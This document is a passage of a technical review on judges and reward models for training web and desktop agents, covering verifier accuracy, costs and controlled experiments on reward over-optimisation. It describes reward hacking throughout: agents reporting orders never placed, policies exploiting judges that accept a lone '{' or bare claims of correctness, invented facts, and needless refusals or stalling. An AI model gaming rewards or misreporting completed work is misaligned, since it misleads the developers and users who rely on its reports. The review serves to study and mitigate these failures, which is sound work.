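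The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because Rosset and colleagues emphasise the share of failures accepted as successes, while Sun and colleagues emphasise accuracy. The Universal Verifier's accuracy was 81% on the first set and 88% on the second, neither higher than Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on OSReward.

The choice of model also matters. With a plain prompt on OSReward, GPT-5.2 accepted 7.8% of failures and rejected 27% of successes, close to the Universal Verifier's 8% and 31% on its second set. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failures on the first set. They attribute the system's advantage to its design, not its model. The design clearly helps, because the other two judges did worse with GPT-5.2 on the same attempts, but much of the strictness seems to come from GPT-5.2.

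The test sets differ in ways that favour the Universal Verifier. Its human-labelled attempts are all at web tasks and all by one small agent, Fara-7B. OSReward includes stronger agents, whose failures may be more convincing, and desktop programs, which were harder to judge. The researchers also used the Universal Verifier's test set to improve it over 32 rounds of changes, so its 1% figure is probably too low for new tasks.

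The labels for the second set have a more serious problem, because annotators first judged each attempt independently but could revise their labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The table uses the revised labels. Of 34 individual changes, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. The published rates imply that the number of attempts labelled successful fell from about 29 to about 17. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that were labelled successful in the independent judgements.

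Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator described rechecking the screenshots and finding that services the agent had listed for a parcel shop did not appear in them. But the annotators had no chance to make similar changes in response to WebJudge or the WebVoyager judge, which makes the comparison unfair to those two judges.

The problem also weakens the claim that the system agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.57 between two annotators working independently but only 0.39 between their combined labels and the system.

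When most attempts fail, rewards can be unreliable even if the system accepts only a small share of the failures. On the second set, the rates imply that the system accepted 15 attempts, 4 of which were failures whichever set of labels is used. More than a quarter of the rewards would therefore have gone to failed attempts.

The test sets, labels and choice of model together seem to explain most of the difference. Running the Universal Verifier on OSReward's hard subset would show how much of the verifier's advantage remains.

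In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people checked 480 attempts that the judge had accepted, without seeing its scores, and found 475 full successes and 5 partial ones. The test covered 16 applications in the project's own environment, so it provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on unfamiliar websites.

Some errors also occur because the screen doesn't show all the relevant information. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that inspects the application itself. On OSWorld, this judge left 22% of attempts undecided and accepted 13.9% of failures, compared with 27.9% accepted by a judge that relied on a vision-language model. An outside developer can rarely inspect a live shop's application, although an agent could check its own purchase in the user's order history.

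### What a verdict costs

Labelling OSReward took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes for each attempt in the final set. Model judges are much cheaper, at about $86 for the whole set with Claude Opus 4.8 (8 cents an attempt) and about $45 with GPT-5.5 (4 cents an attempt), according to Sun and colleagues' cost table.

Training needs many more verdicts. In their example, a modest run has 200 updates, each using 16 tasks with 16 attempts per task, for a total of 51,200 verdicts. These would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. A large company could easily afford that, but a university group that needs many runs might not.

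Systems with many steps need many more model calls. The Universal Verifier made about 65 calls for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots. At that rate, the same training run would need about 3.3 million calls, though smaller models could handle some of them.

### OS-Shepherd: a cheaper judge trained on success labels

Sun and colleagues trained their own judge, OS-Shepherd, to reduce this cost. They collected verdicts from several strong models and kept only the attempts on which almost all the models agreed. This gave 96,600 training examples from about 70,000 attempts, without new human labels. However, if all the models mistake a failed attempt for a success, it enters the training data labelled as a success.

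A short stage of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 attempts followed. In most of them, the agent had failed but declared the task complete, and the model judged the attempt correctly only some of the time.

The 9-billion-parameter version started from Qwen3.5-9B. Training raised its accuracy on OSReward from 76.7% to 86.1% and cut the share of failed tasks it accepted as successful from 40% to 14%. On the hard subset, that share fell from 86% to 42%. Judging all of OSReward cost $1.36, and the example training run would cost about $68. A 35-billion-parameter version did little better.

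This strictness also made the model reject more successes. On the hard subset, the share it accepted fell from 98% to 66%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which cost $2.02 for the full set, was less accurate than OS-Shepherd on that subset (57.0% against 60.2%) but scored higher when successes and failures counted equally (65.2% against 61.9%). OS-Shepherd therefore mainly suits developers who care most about catching failures.

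Sun and colleagues also tested the judge on OSWorld, AndroidWorld (a benchmark of phone tasks) and WebArena, none of whose tasks were in its training data. Measured against each benchmark's own checks, it was the best open judge on the first two and close to the leading commercial models on WebArena. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, it caught many more failures than general Qwen models, but its average accuracy across successes and failures was roughly level with theirs, so mostly its strictness transferred.

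The *WebArena* result is also a test of transfer, but a mild one, because the training data included some new attempts on *WebArena*'s own websites. Those attempts accounted for less than 1% of the verdicts collected. By *Mind2Web*'s definitions, the result tests new tasks on known sites.

Training on a narrow range of tasks can make a judge worse. *CUARewardBench* tested SE-WSM-7B, a reward model trained on 860 attempts at 43 tasks, all in Chrome. Across ten kinds of desktop task, it was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model it started from, and it accepted only 20% of successful attempts. OS-Shepherd was trained on about 80 times as many attempts, which covered web, desktop and phone tasks and came from agents in at least five model families. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

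## Controlled experiments on over-optimisation

Tests against human labels measure how often a judge is wrong about attempts that already exist. When a developer trains an agent on the judge's scores, the agent produces new attempts, and the kinds that score well become more common whether or not they succeed. Over-optimisation means optimising a policy for a learned reward until its true performance levels off or falls.

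Most controlled experiments on over-optimisation use language models that write answers, because researchers can score thousands of answers quickly. A web agent has to attempt a whole task to produce one data point. The mechanism should be the same for web agents, but the numbers may not carry over.

### How a 99% accurate model can reward fake orders

Suppose half of the chair agent's attempts end with the right order and 49% fail in an obvious way. In the other 1%, the agent opens an old order-confirmation page and reports success. The reward model gives right orders 0.9 and obvious failures 0.1, but it gives the old confirmation page 1.0 because hardly any labelled attempts looked like that. It therefore scores 99% of attempts correctly.

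On a test site that resets after each attempt, the software can make n attempts and keep the one with the highest score. If any attempt is a fake, a fake scores highest, so the chance of keeping a correct order is 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

| Attempts to choose from | Average learned score | Right orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 37% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.7% |

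A developer who watched only the learned score would see steady progress. Picking the attempt with the highest score also favours attempts that the reward model overrates. With five attempts this hardly matters, because most high scores belong to correct orders, but 500 attempts nearly always include a high-scoring fake. Training can exploit these errors further, because the policy with the highest learned reward fakes every order, and nobody has labelled the behaviour of such an agent.

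### A large model in place of human labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels to measure over-optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

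They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀, a new policy π and answers y, it is

KL = average, over answers y from π, of log[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)]

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the starting policy ticks "free delivery" a fifth of the time and the new policy always does, the divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats.

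Best-of-n selection has a simple formula. An answer that scores higher than a share u of the policy's answers becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and for the best of n answers the average of log u is −1/n. This gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Ties between answers make the divergence smaller.

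Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward, R, follows a different curve for each method. With d = √KL,

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, with R in standard deviations of the gold score, the gain is 0.75 at 1 nat, which corresponds to choosing the best of about six samples. The gain peaks at 1.0 at 4 nats (the best of about 150), falls back to 0.75 at 9 nats (the best of about 22,000), and reaches zero at 16 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55.

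The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 would move the peak from 4 to 6.25 nats and raise its height from 1.0 to 1.25. More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons helped, but four passes over the same 2,000 did not.

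Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by two kinds of error. If the reward model's errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. Such errors lower α but can't make the true reward fall. They attribute most of β to answers unlike the training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" stops holding. Their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for more capable models, which include today's far stronger web agents.

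### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with three such methods, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results. Policies with loose limits on KL often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

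Gold reward can also level off instead of collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned score was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

Their policies also learned different bad habits from two reward models, neither of which could distinguish true answers from false ones. One model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered,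 up from 10% and 21%. Similarly, a web reward model that overrates confident closing claims might teach an agent to report orders it never placed, while one that overrates caution might teach it to keep browsing.

More preference data reduced over-optimisation. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

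*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the best achievable gain as growing roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Optimising beyond a budget of about log M adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. Taken at face value, the formula implies that collecting ten times as many comparisons as WebArbiter's 30,000 would raise the useful budget by only 22% and the achievable gain by 11%.

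They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less well between √log M and log M, which explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the benefit may come partly from the variety of prompts. That would matter for web agents, because a developer can choose between labelling more steps on the same sites and adding new sites.

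A high learned score is also a poor reason to prefer one reward model over another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by having each select the best of up to 405 answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but the gold model scored those answers lowest.

### Guided web search is a mild test

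The best-of-n formula also gives a rough measure of how much optimisation pressure the WebArena-Lite experiments put on their reward models. Choosing the best of five actions produces a KL divergence from the original policy of at most log 5 − 4/5, or about 0.81 nats. Divergence adds up over steps, so a ten-step attempt reaches up to about 8 nats. This estimate is for an idealised agent that samples five independent proposals at each step and ranks them by a fixed score. Duplicate proposals would lower the divergence, and WebArbiter's knockout tournaments may not follow a fixed ranking.

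Choosing the best of about 9,000 complete attempts would also give about 8 nats, but it would be riskier than guided search, which never has more than five proposals to choose from at each step. If the policy proposes an exploit once in every 1,000 actions, the exploit is available to guided search at only 0.5% of steps, and in about 5% of ten-step attempts. In a training run of 51,200 attempts, the size that Sun and colleagues used to estimate judging costs, the policy would propose the exploit about 500 times even if training didn't make it more common. Training will make it more common if the reward model rates it highly.

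Reinforcement learning can also move a policy much further from its starting point than 8 nats of KL divergence. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), policies trained once on a fixed reward model collapsed beyond about 200 nats. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. Still, the gains from WebArbiter and SurfPRM in guided search are weak evidence that either model would stay reliable during long training.

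### Predicting which exploit a policy finds first

A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces and that the judge sometimes accepts. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict exploits before training. They called the product of three numbers an exploit's exposure:

exposure = responses per update × share that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

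If 4% of the 256 responses in each update use an exploit, and the judge wrongly rewards 60% of those, the exploit is rewarded about six times per update.

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved maths problems, and language models judged its answers by comparing them with a reference. Earlier work had found that such judges sometimes accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers chose 14 patterns of this kind and measured how often each judge accepted them on 471 problems. They then sampled the policy to see how often it produced each pattern.

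The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then trained the policy with the judge as the only source of reward. The table counts the runs in which each method correctly identified the first exploit to take hold.

| Runs | Runs with an exploit | Named by exposure | Named by the judge's acceptance rate alone |
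|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One pattern blocked by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two patterns seeded | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The one wrong prediction failed because the judge accepted the predicted exploit only slightly more often than the policy's responses in general (30% versus 26%). The training algorithm rewards a response for beating the average of its group, so an exploit with an ordinary acceptance rate gains little.

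A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would learn to exploit it. The policy learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model that judge came from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one run of three.

The policy learned exploits only on hard problems. When real successes are rare, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group. In this experiment, accepted exploits on hard problems pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as those on easy problems. Long web tasks also have few successes, so they may be especially vulnerable.

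A web developer could run a similar audit by having people find the false successes in a few hundred attempts, sorting them by type, and checking how often the reward model accepts each type. But Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy on maths, with known exploits that they had deliberately made common. An audit can't list an exploit that the agent will discover only after it has changed. It also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a second one that the judge accepted more often took over later.

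### Rewards that rise while success stays at zero

A judge that reads images can fail in the same way. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to fit a nut onto a peg. A prompted vision-language model judged from videos whether each attempt had succeeded. The rewards it gave rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero in all five runs.

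The judge often reported success too early, such as when the arm had only picked up the object. A web judge makes a similar mistake when it counts adding a chair to the basket as buying it. The arm's judge was not trained on preferences, so the result shows how damaging false successes can be, but not how often a preference-trained model would produce them.

The researchers reduced the errors by rewriting the judge's instructions. A second model proposed new wording, and they tested it on a few demonstrations, giving 100 times as much weight to rejecting unfinished attempts as to accepting finished ones. Policies trained using the judge with its new instructions did better on several tasks. The weighting is risky because an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores almost perfectly.

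### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret, where regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The fake orders are a small example. The reward model scores 99% of the starting policy's attempts correctly, yet the policy with the highest learned reward never buys a chair, so its regret is as large as possible. The 99% figure does not apply to this policy, which behaves differently from the starting one.

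A common safeguard is to subtract λ × KL from the reward, where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse what happens as this penalty weakens. The best policy under the penalised reward makes each attempt y more or less likely according to its learned score r(y):

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ λ)

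A reward model that overrates an attempt by e multiplies that attempt's weight by exp(e ÷ λ), so the effect of an error grows exponentially as λ shrinks. In the chair example, a fake scores only 0.1 more than a correct order.

| λ | Right orders | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that a small enough average error guarantees a small loss of true reward, but the guarantee multiplies the error by a factor that can be as large as exp(2S ÷ λ) ÷ λ, where S is the largest possible score. For S = 1 and λ = 0.1, that factor is about 5 billion, which would make the guarantee useless even for an average error of 0.001. Collecting more pairs of the same kind may not help, because the scores can be far from the true reward even when the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum.

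### How much a KL penalty helps

The table suggests a λ near 0.1, but a developer who has only the learned score can't tell where the peak is. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. It made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in their experiments to the penalty, and the gold reward fell further from its peak when the penalty was weaker.

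Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can fail completely. If the learned reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are common enough, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying close to the starting policy and being no more useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. Web-Shepherd's scores always lie between 0 and 1, so no single score can be arbitrarily high.

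A more likely problem for web agents is a reward model that overrates something the policy already does often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and a starting true reward of 0.31. When the reward model overrated two rare outputs, the true reward rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as optimisation continued. When it overrated a common output, even a method that could make only limited changes to the policy drove the true reward down to 0.04. Penalising distance from the starting policy gives little protection in the second case, because the policy doesn't have to move far to exploit the error. An agent that already tends to claim success too soon would have this problem if the reward model overrated those claims.

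### Several reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed using an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking their average or minimum. An exploit that works on one model may not work on the others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging works if the models' errors cancel out, with the remaining loss shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share.

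Reward models often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately, but some exploits worked on every member. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of a Qwen score and a Llama score. Its answers grew to an average of 728 tokens, and another model judged them better than the untrained policy's 61% of the time, compared with 67% for training on one reward model.

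An ensemble of web reward models might have the same weakness. WebArbiter and SurfPRM were trained on the same human demonstrations, so both may reflect the annotators' habits. If neither was trained on fake confirmation pages, combining their scores may be of little use in judging one.

### Fresh labels for the current policy

New labels can correct reward-model errors that appear only after the policy has changed. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds. In each round they used a gold model instead of people to label answers from the latest policy, then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again.

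Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and the later policies no longer collapsed at high KL. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Restarting from the original policy each time was safest, because policies that had already learned to exploit a reward model often failed to recover. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns, with the benefit growing as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

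Fresh labels should suit web agents, because they cover pages that an agent reaches only after training. But labelling an agent's work takes more effort than labelling short answers, because judging whether it ordered the right chair, for example, can mean reading a long record.

### Stopping early and checking at random

Since the learned score keeps rising past the peak, a developer needs another measure to know when to stop training. The simplest option is to have people check the agent's attempts at a fixed set of tasks after every stage and keep the best version.

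Such checks need many attempts to detect a small fall in success rate. With 100 attempts per version and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 points takes about 800 attempts per version, which would take more than 600 hours at the 47 minutes per attempt that OSReward's labelling took. Running every version on the same tasks would help, as would using tasks whose results a program can check. Even with accurate checks, early stopping can only select the best version from a training run, not improve it.

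Trusted checks can instead become part of the training reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned score with the gold score for a random share of answers, and subtracted a penalty if the learned score had been much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Frequent checks with small penalties worked best. Policies trained with checks on 20% of answers beat the untrained policy 71% of the time, compared with 67% for checks on 2% and 67% for no checks. A developer could do something similar by querying the order database after one in five purchases on a test site. However, the gold model in the experiment gave instant scores, and human checks would be slower and less consistent.

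### Adding rules

Rules can remove some exploits entirely, but only if they test the right thing. For example, a query to the shop's database shows whether an order exists, however convincing a fake confirmation page looks.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their rewards came from automatic rules, not preference models. A reward for the form of the response encouraged unnecessary refusals, and the smallest model received reward without doing the task in 42.6% of cases. Adding a comparison with reference answers cut this to 25.5%. Also adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, because mentioning an object is easier than looking for it. In a separate test on charts, using a vision-language model to check the evidence reduced the problem.

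Larger models exploited the rewards less, but increasing scale did not eliminate the problem. After training with the reward for form alone, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did worse than before in 54.9% of comparisons.

Blocking one exploit at a time may only delay over-optimisation. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the exploit that had dominated an earlier run, a different one became dominant 10 or 20 updates later than the first had. Checking the finished order catches more exploits, because any that ends without the right chair fails the same check.

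## Experiments that train web agents on a learned reward

No published experiment seems to have trained a web agent on the scores of a reward model fitted to preferences between web actions. Web-Shepherd and the models built by Zhang and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues were tested by ranking recorded actions and by guiding an agent at run time. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports only ranking tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on real sites is unstable without feedback on each step. That would be a good reason to train an agent on the verdicts of their model, WebArbiter, but their experiments go no further than using it to guide search.

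The Web-Shepherd paper treats best-of-five search as a practical way to reveal over-optimisation without reinforcement learning, but search is a much milder test than training.

Several papers from 2026 train web or desktop agents on a model's judgements. The rewards come from prompted judges or models trained on labels of success and failure. These papers are the closest evidence on how a reward model trained on preferences might behave when used to train agents.

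### Ways to feed a learned reward into training

The simplest method uses a model's judgement of the finished attempt as the reward. It requires one judgement per attempt but gives every action the same credit.

A developer can also add a score for each step. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* computes the credit for an action as

credit = outcome advantage + 0.5 × step advantage

The outcome advantage measures how the whole attempt compares with other attempts at the same task. The step advantage measures how the action's score compares with the scores of all steps in those attempts.

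A third option is to use a learned progress score, such as Web-Shepherd's, as a potential and reward the agent only for changes in that score. This is called potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes step rewards for reasoning tasks as a direct application of it. Adding step scores directly to the reward may change the best policy.

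WebArbiter and SurfPRM produce choices instead of scores, so training agents with them requires a different method. One possibility is the method *ARBOR* (2026) uses to train search agents. It compares attempts at the same question in pairs, averages each attempt's results, subtracts the group's average, and adds the difference to the usual reward. The comparisons can distinguish between attempts even when they all have the same outcome. WebArbiter and SurfPRM compare actions on a single page, so a web version would have to sample several actions on that page and reward each one according to the share of comparisons it wins.

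### What comparing attempts corrects

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

As in WebArbiter's second stage of training, whatever beats the group average becomes more likely.

Suppose two of four attempts buy the right chair and two fail, so the true rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the successes an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. If the reward model adds 0.3 to every attempt at this task, the rewards become 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The average rises to 0.8 but the advantages stay the same, so an error that is the same for every attempt at a task does no harm.

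An error that is the same for every action on a page can still harm training. In the earlier cart example, the model adds 0.3 to every action on the page, so going straight to the checkout totals 1.3 and five idle clicks total 1.5. If two attempts take each route and the algorithm sums the step scores, the average is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the purchases get −1 and the idle attempts get +1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so a lead of only 0.2 fully reverses the training signal.

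The formula in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards* largely avoids this problem because it credits each action for its own score, not for the scores of later steps. An offset in the cart therefore raises the credit of every action there equally, which adds noise but on average favours none of them.

Potential-based shaping has no effect when GRPO compares only the attempts' total rewards, there is no discounting, and the final potential is 0. Shaping then changes every total by the same amount, the negative of the starting potential, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average. To benefit from a progress score, the algorithm has to credit each action separately with the rewards that follow it.

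### The nearest experiments

WebRL (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of training a web agent on a learned reward. The agent practised on self-hosted websites with a reward from a trained outcome model, and the system generated new tasks as the agent improved. Hu and colleagues report that WebRL trains this model on the agent's own current attempts so that the agent is less able to game the reward. The model's labels record task success rather than preferences.

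*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent on live websites, using tasks written by a language model. Its reward combined rules for single steps with WebJudge, a prompted judge by Xue and colleagues, which it used to score task completion, click accuracy and efficiency.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trained an agent on live sites, but with a single verdict per attempt. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters first learned to imitate 412 successful attempts by a much larger model. It then practised on about 2,200 tasks, earning a positive reward only when an attempt followed the required format and a judge model accepted it. One version used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and another used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

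The table gives the main results. The starting point is the agent after imitation for Yang and colleagues, and an agent trained on the final check alone for *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards*.

| Experiment | Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, live sites | Prompted judge and step rules | Generated tasks on popular sites | Tasks on 87 sites outside training | 2.01 (untrained) to 3.56 out of 5 |
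| Guo and colleagues, *WebArena* | Prompted judge and step rules | *WebArena*'s test tasks | The same tasks | 27.4% (untrained) to 38.1%, best of five attempts |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 2,200 tasks on live sites | Three live-web benchmarks | 52.0% to 68.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B judge | Judge trained on GPT-4.1's success labels | 2,200 tasks on live sites | Three live-web benchmarks | 52.0% to 68.3% |
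| *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards* | Final check by script, plus step scores from a prompted critic | 75 tasks in Chrome and two office programs | 140 tasks, including those 75 | 30.4% to 34.5% |

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the website, using a language model to predict the page that follows each action. A model then judges the simulated attempt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent can't place a real order by mistake while practicing this way. Ding and colleagues report consistent improvements on *WebArena* and on WebVoyager, a benchmark of open-ended tasks on 15 live websites. However, the page model can also introduce errors. If it invents an order confirmation after a click that would have failed on the real site, even a perfect judge will reward the click. Ding and colleagues mix in real expert attempts to keep training stable.

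### Transfer of the reward and transfer of the agent

An agent's success on a new website doesn't show that its reward model would work there. Suppose an agent trains on shopping sites and then books a medical appointment. The agent doesn't use the reward model while booking, so it can succeed even if the model can't tell a confirmed appointment from an abandoned form. To test whether the reward model transfers, and not only the agent, a developer would use a reward model fitted to shopping sites to train an agent on booking sites, then count real bookings.

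None of the experiments in the table includes that second test. GPT-4.1 and WebJudge have no set of training websites to transfer from, although their accuracy could still vary between sites. The 8B judge does have such a set, but Yang and colleagues tested it on attempts from various stages of their own training. They didn't train an agent on websites withheld from the judge.

The result on 87 websites is the clearest test of agent transfer, but WebJudge scored the attempts in both training and testing. If training had taught the agent to produce attempts that WebJudge overrates, the test score would have risen. The published average also excludes attempts that hit a login wall or a network failure, which were 12 of 87 attempts for the untrained model and 10 of 87 for the trained one.

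Part of the improvement came from adding the agent's highest-scoring attempts to its imitation data, which raised the average from 3.09 to 3.56. The same judge selected these attempts, so this step could reinforce the judge's mistakes as well as good behaviour. Human judgments on the 87 tasks would show how much of the gain is real.

The *WebArena* run is a more independent check because the benchmark has its own tests of success. With a different Qwen model, the same kind of reward raised the success rate by 8.1 points for a single attempt and by 10.7 points for the best of five, so the judge seems to have rewarded real progress. But the agent practised on the test tasks, without access to the answers, so the result doesn't measure performance on new tasks or sites. The gains also varied by site. Success on the map rose from 8.2% to 42.3%, while the other four sites improved by 3.5 to 9.3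 points.

Guo and colleagues also report 71.6% on *WebArena*, but this figure is not evidence for the reward because it comes from a different system. That system relies mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, follows tips that people wrote for each site, and locates elements with a model trained by imitation.

Yang and colleagues tested new tasks on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar websites. They removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, but not the benchmarks' websites, and their imitation data concentrated on popular sites. They don't report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar sites, so the 16-point gain combines at least two of *Mind2Web*'s three kinds of transfer.

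### How the cheap judge compared with its teacher

GPT-4.1's verdicts cost about $545 for a typical training run of 43,200 calls, or 1.3 cents each. Yang and colleagues trained the 8B judge on 12,500 of the agent's attempts, with GPT-4.1's verdicts and reasons as the labels. At the same price, those labels would cost about $160, so using the smaller judge instead of GPT-4.1 could save more than that in a single run.

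On 500 other attempts, the 8B judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time, more often than GPT-4o or a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did. This shows how closely the judge imitates its teacher, GPT-4.1, but doesn't measure its accuracy. *Weblica* (2026), which trains web agents on GPT-4o's verdicts, reports 88% agreement with people. If GPT-4.1 were right that often, the 8B judge could be right anywhere from about 78% to 98% of the time, depending on how often it was right when the two disagreed.

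Agents trained with the two judges had nearly the same average success rate, but their results on the separate benchmarks differed:

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| Trained with GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

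Online-Mind2Web is Xue and colleagues' 300-task benchmark, and DeepShop consists of shopping tasks with several requirements. The published average weights each benchmark equally, although WebVoyager has 595 tasks here and DeepShop's percentages are consistent only with 150. If every task is weighted equally, the agent trained with GPT-4.1 leads the agent trained with the cheap judge by about two points (70.6% against 68.4%). That gap could easily be chance, so the cheap judge worked about as well for training as GPT-4.1, its teacher.

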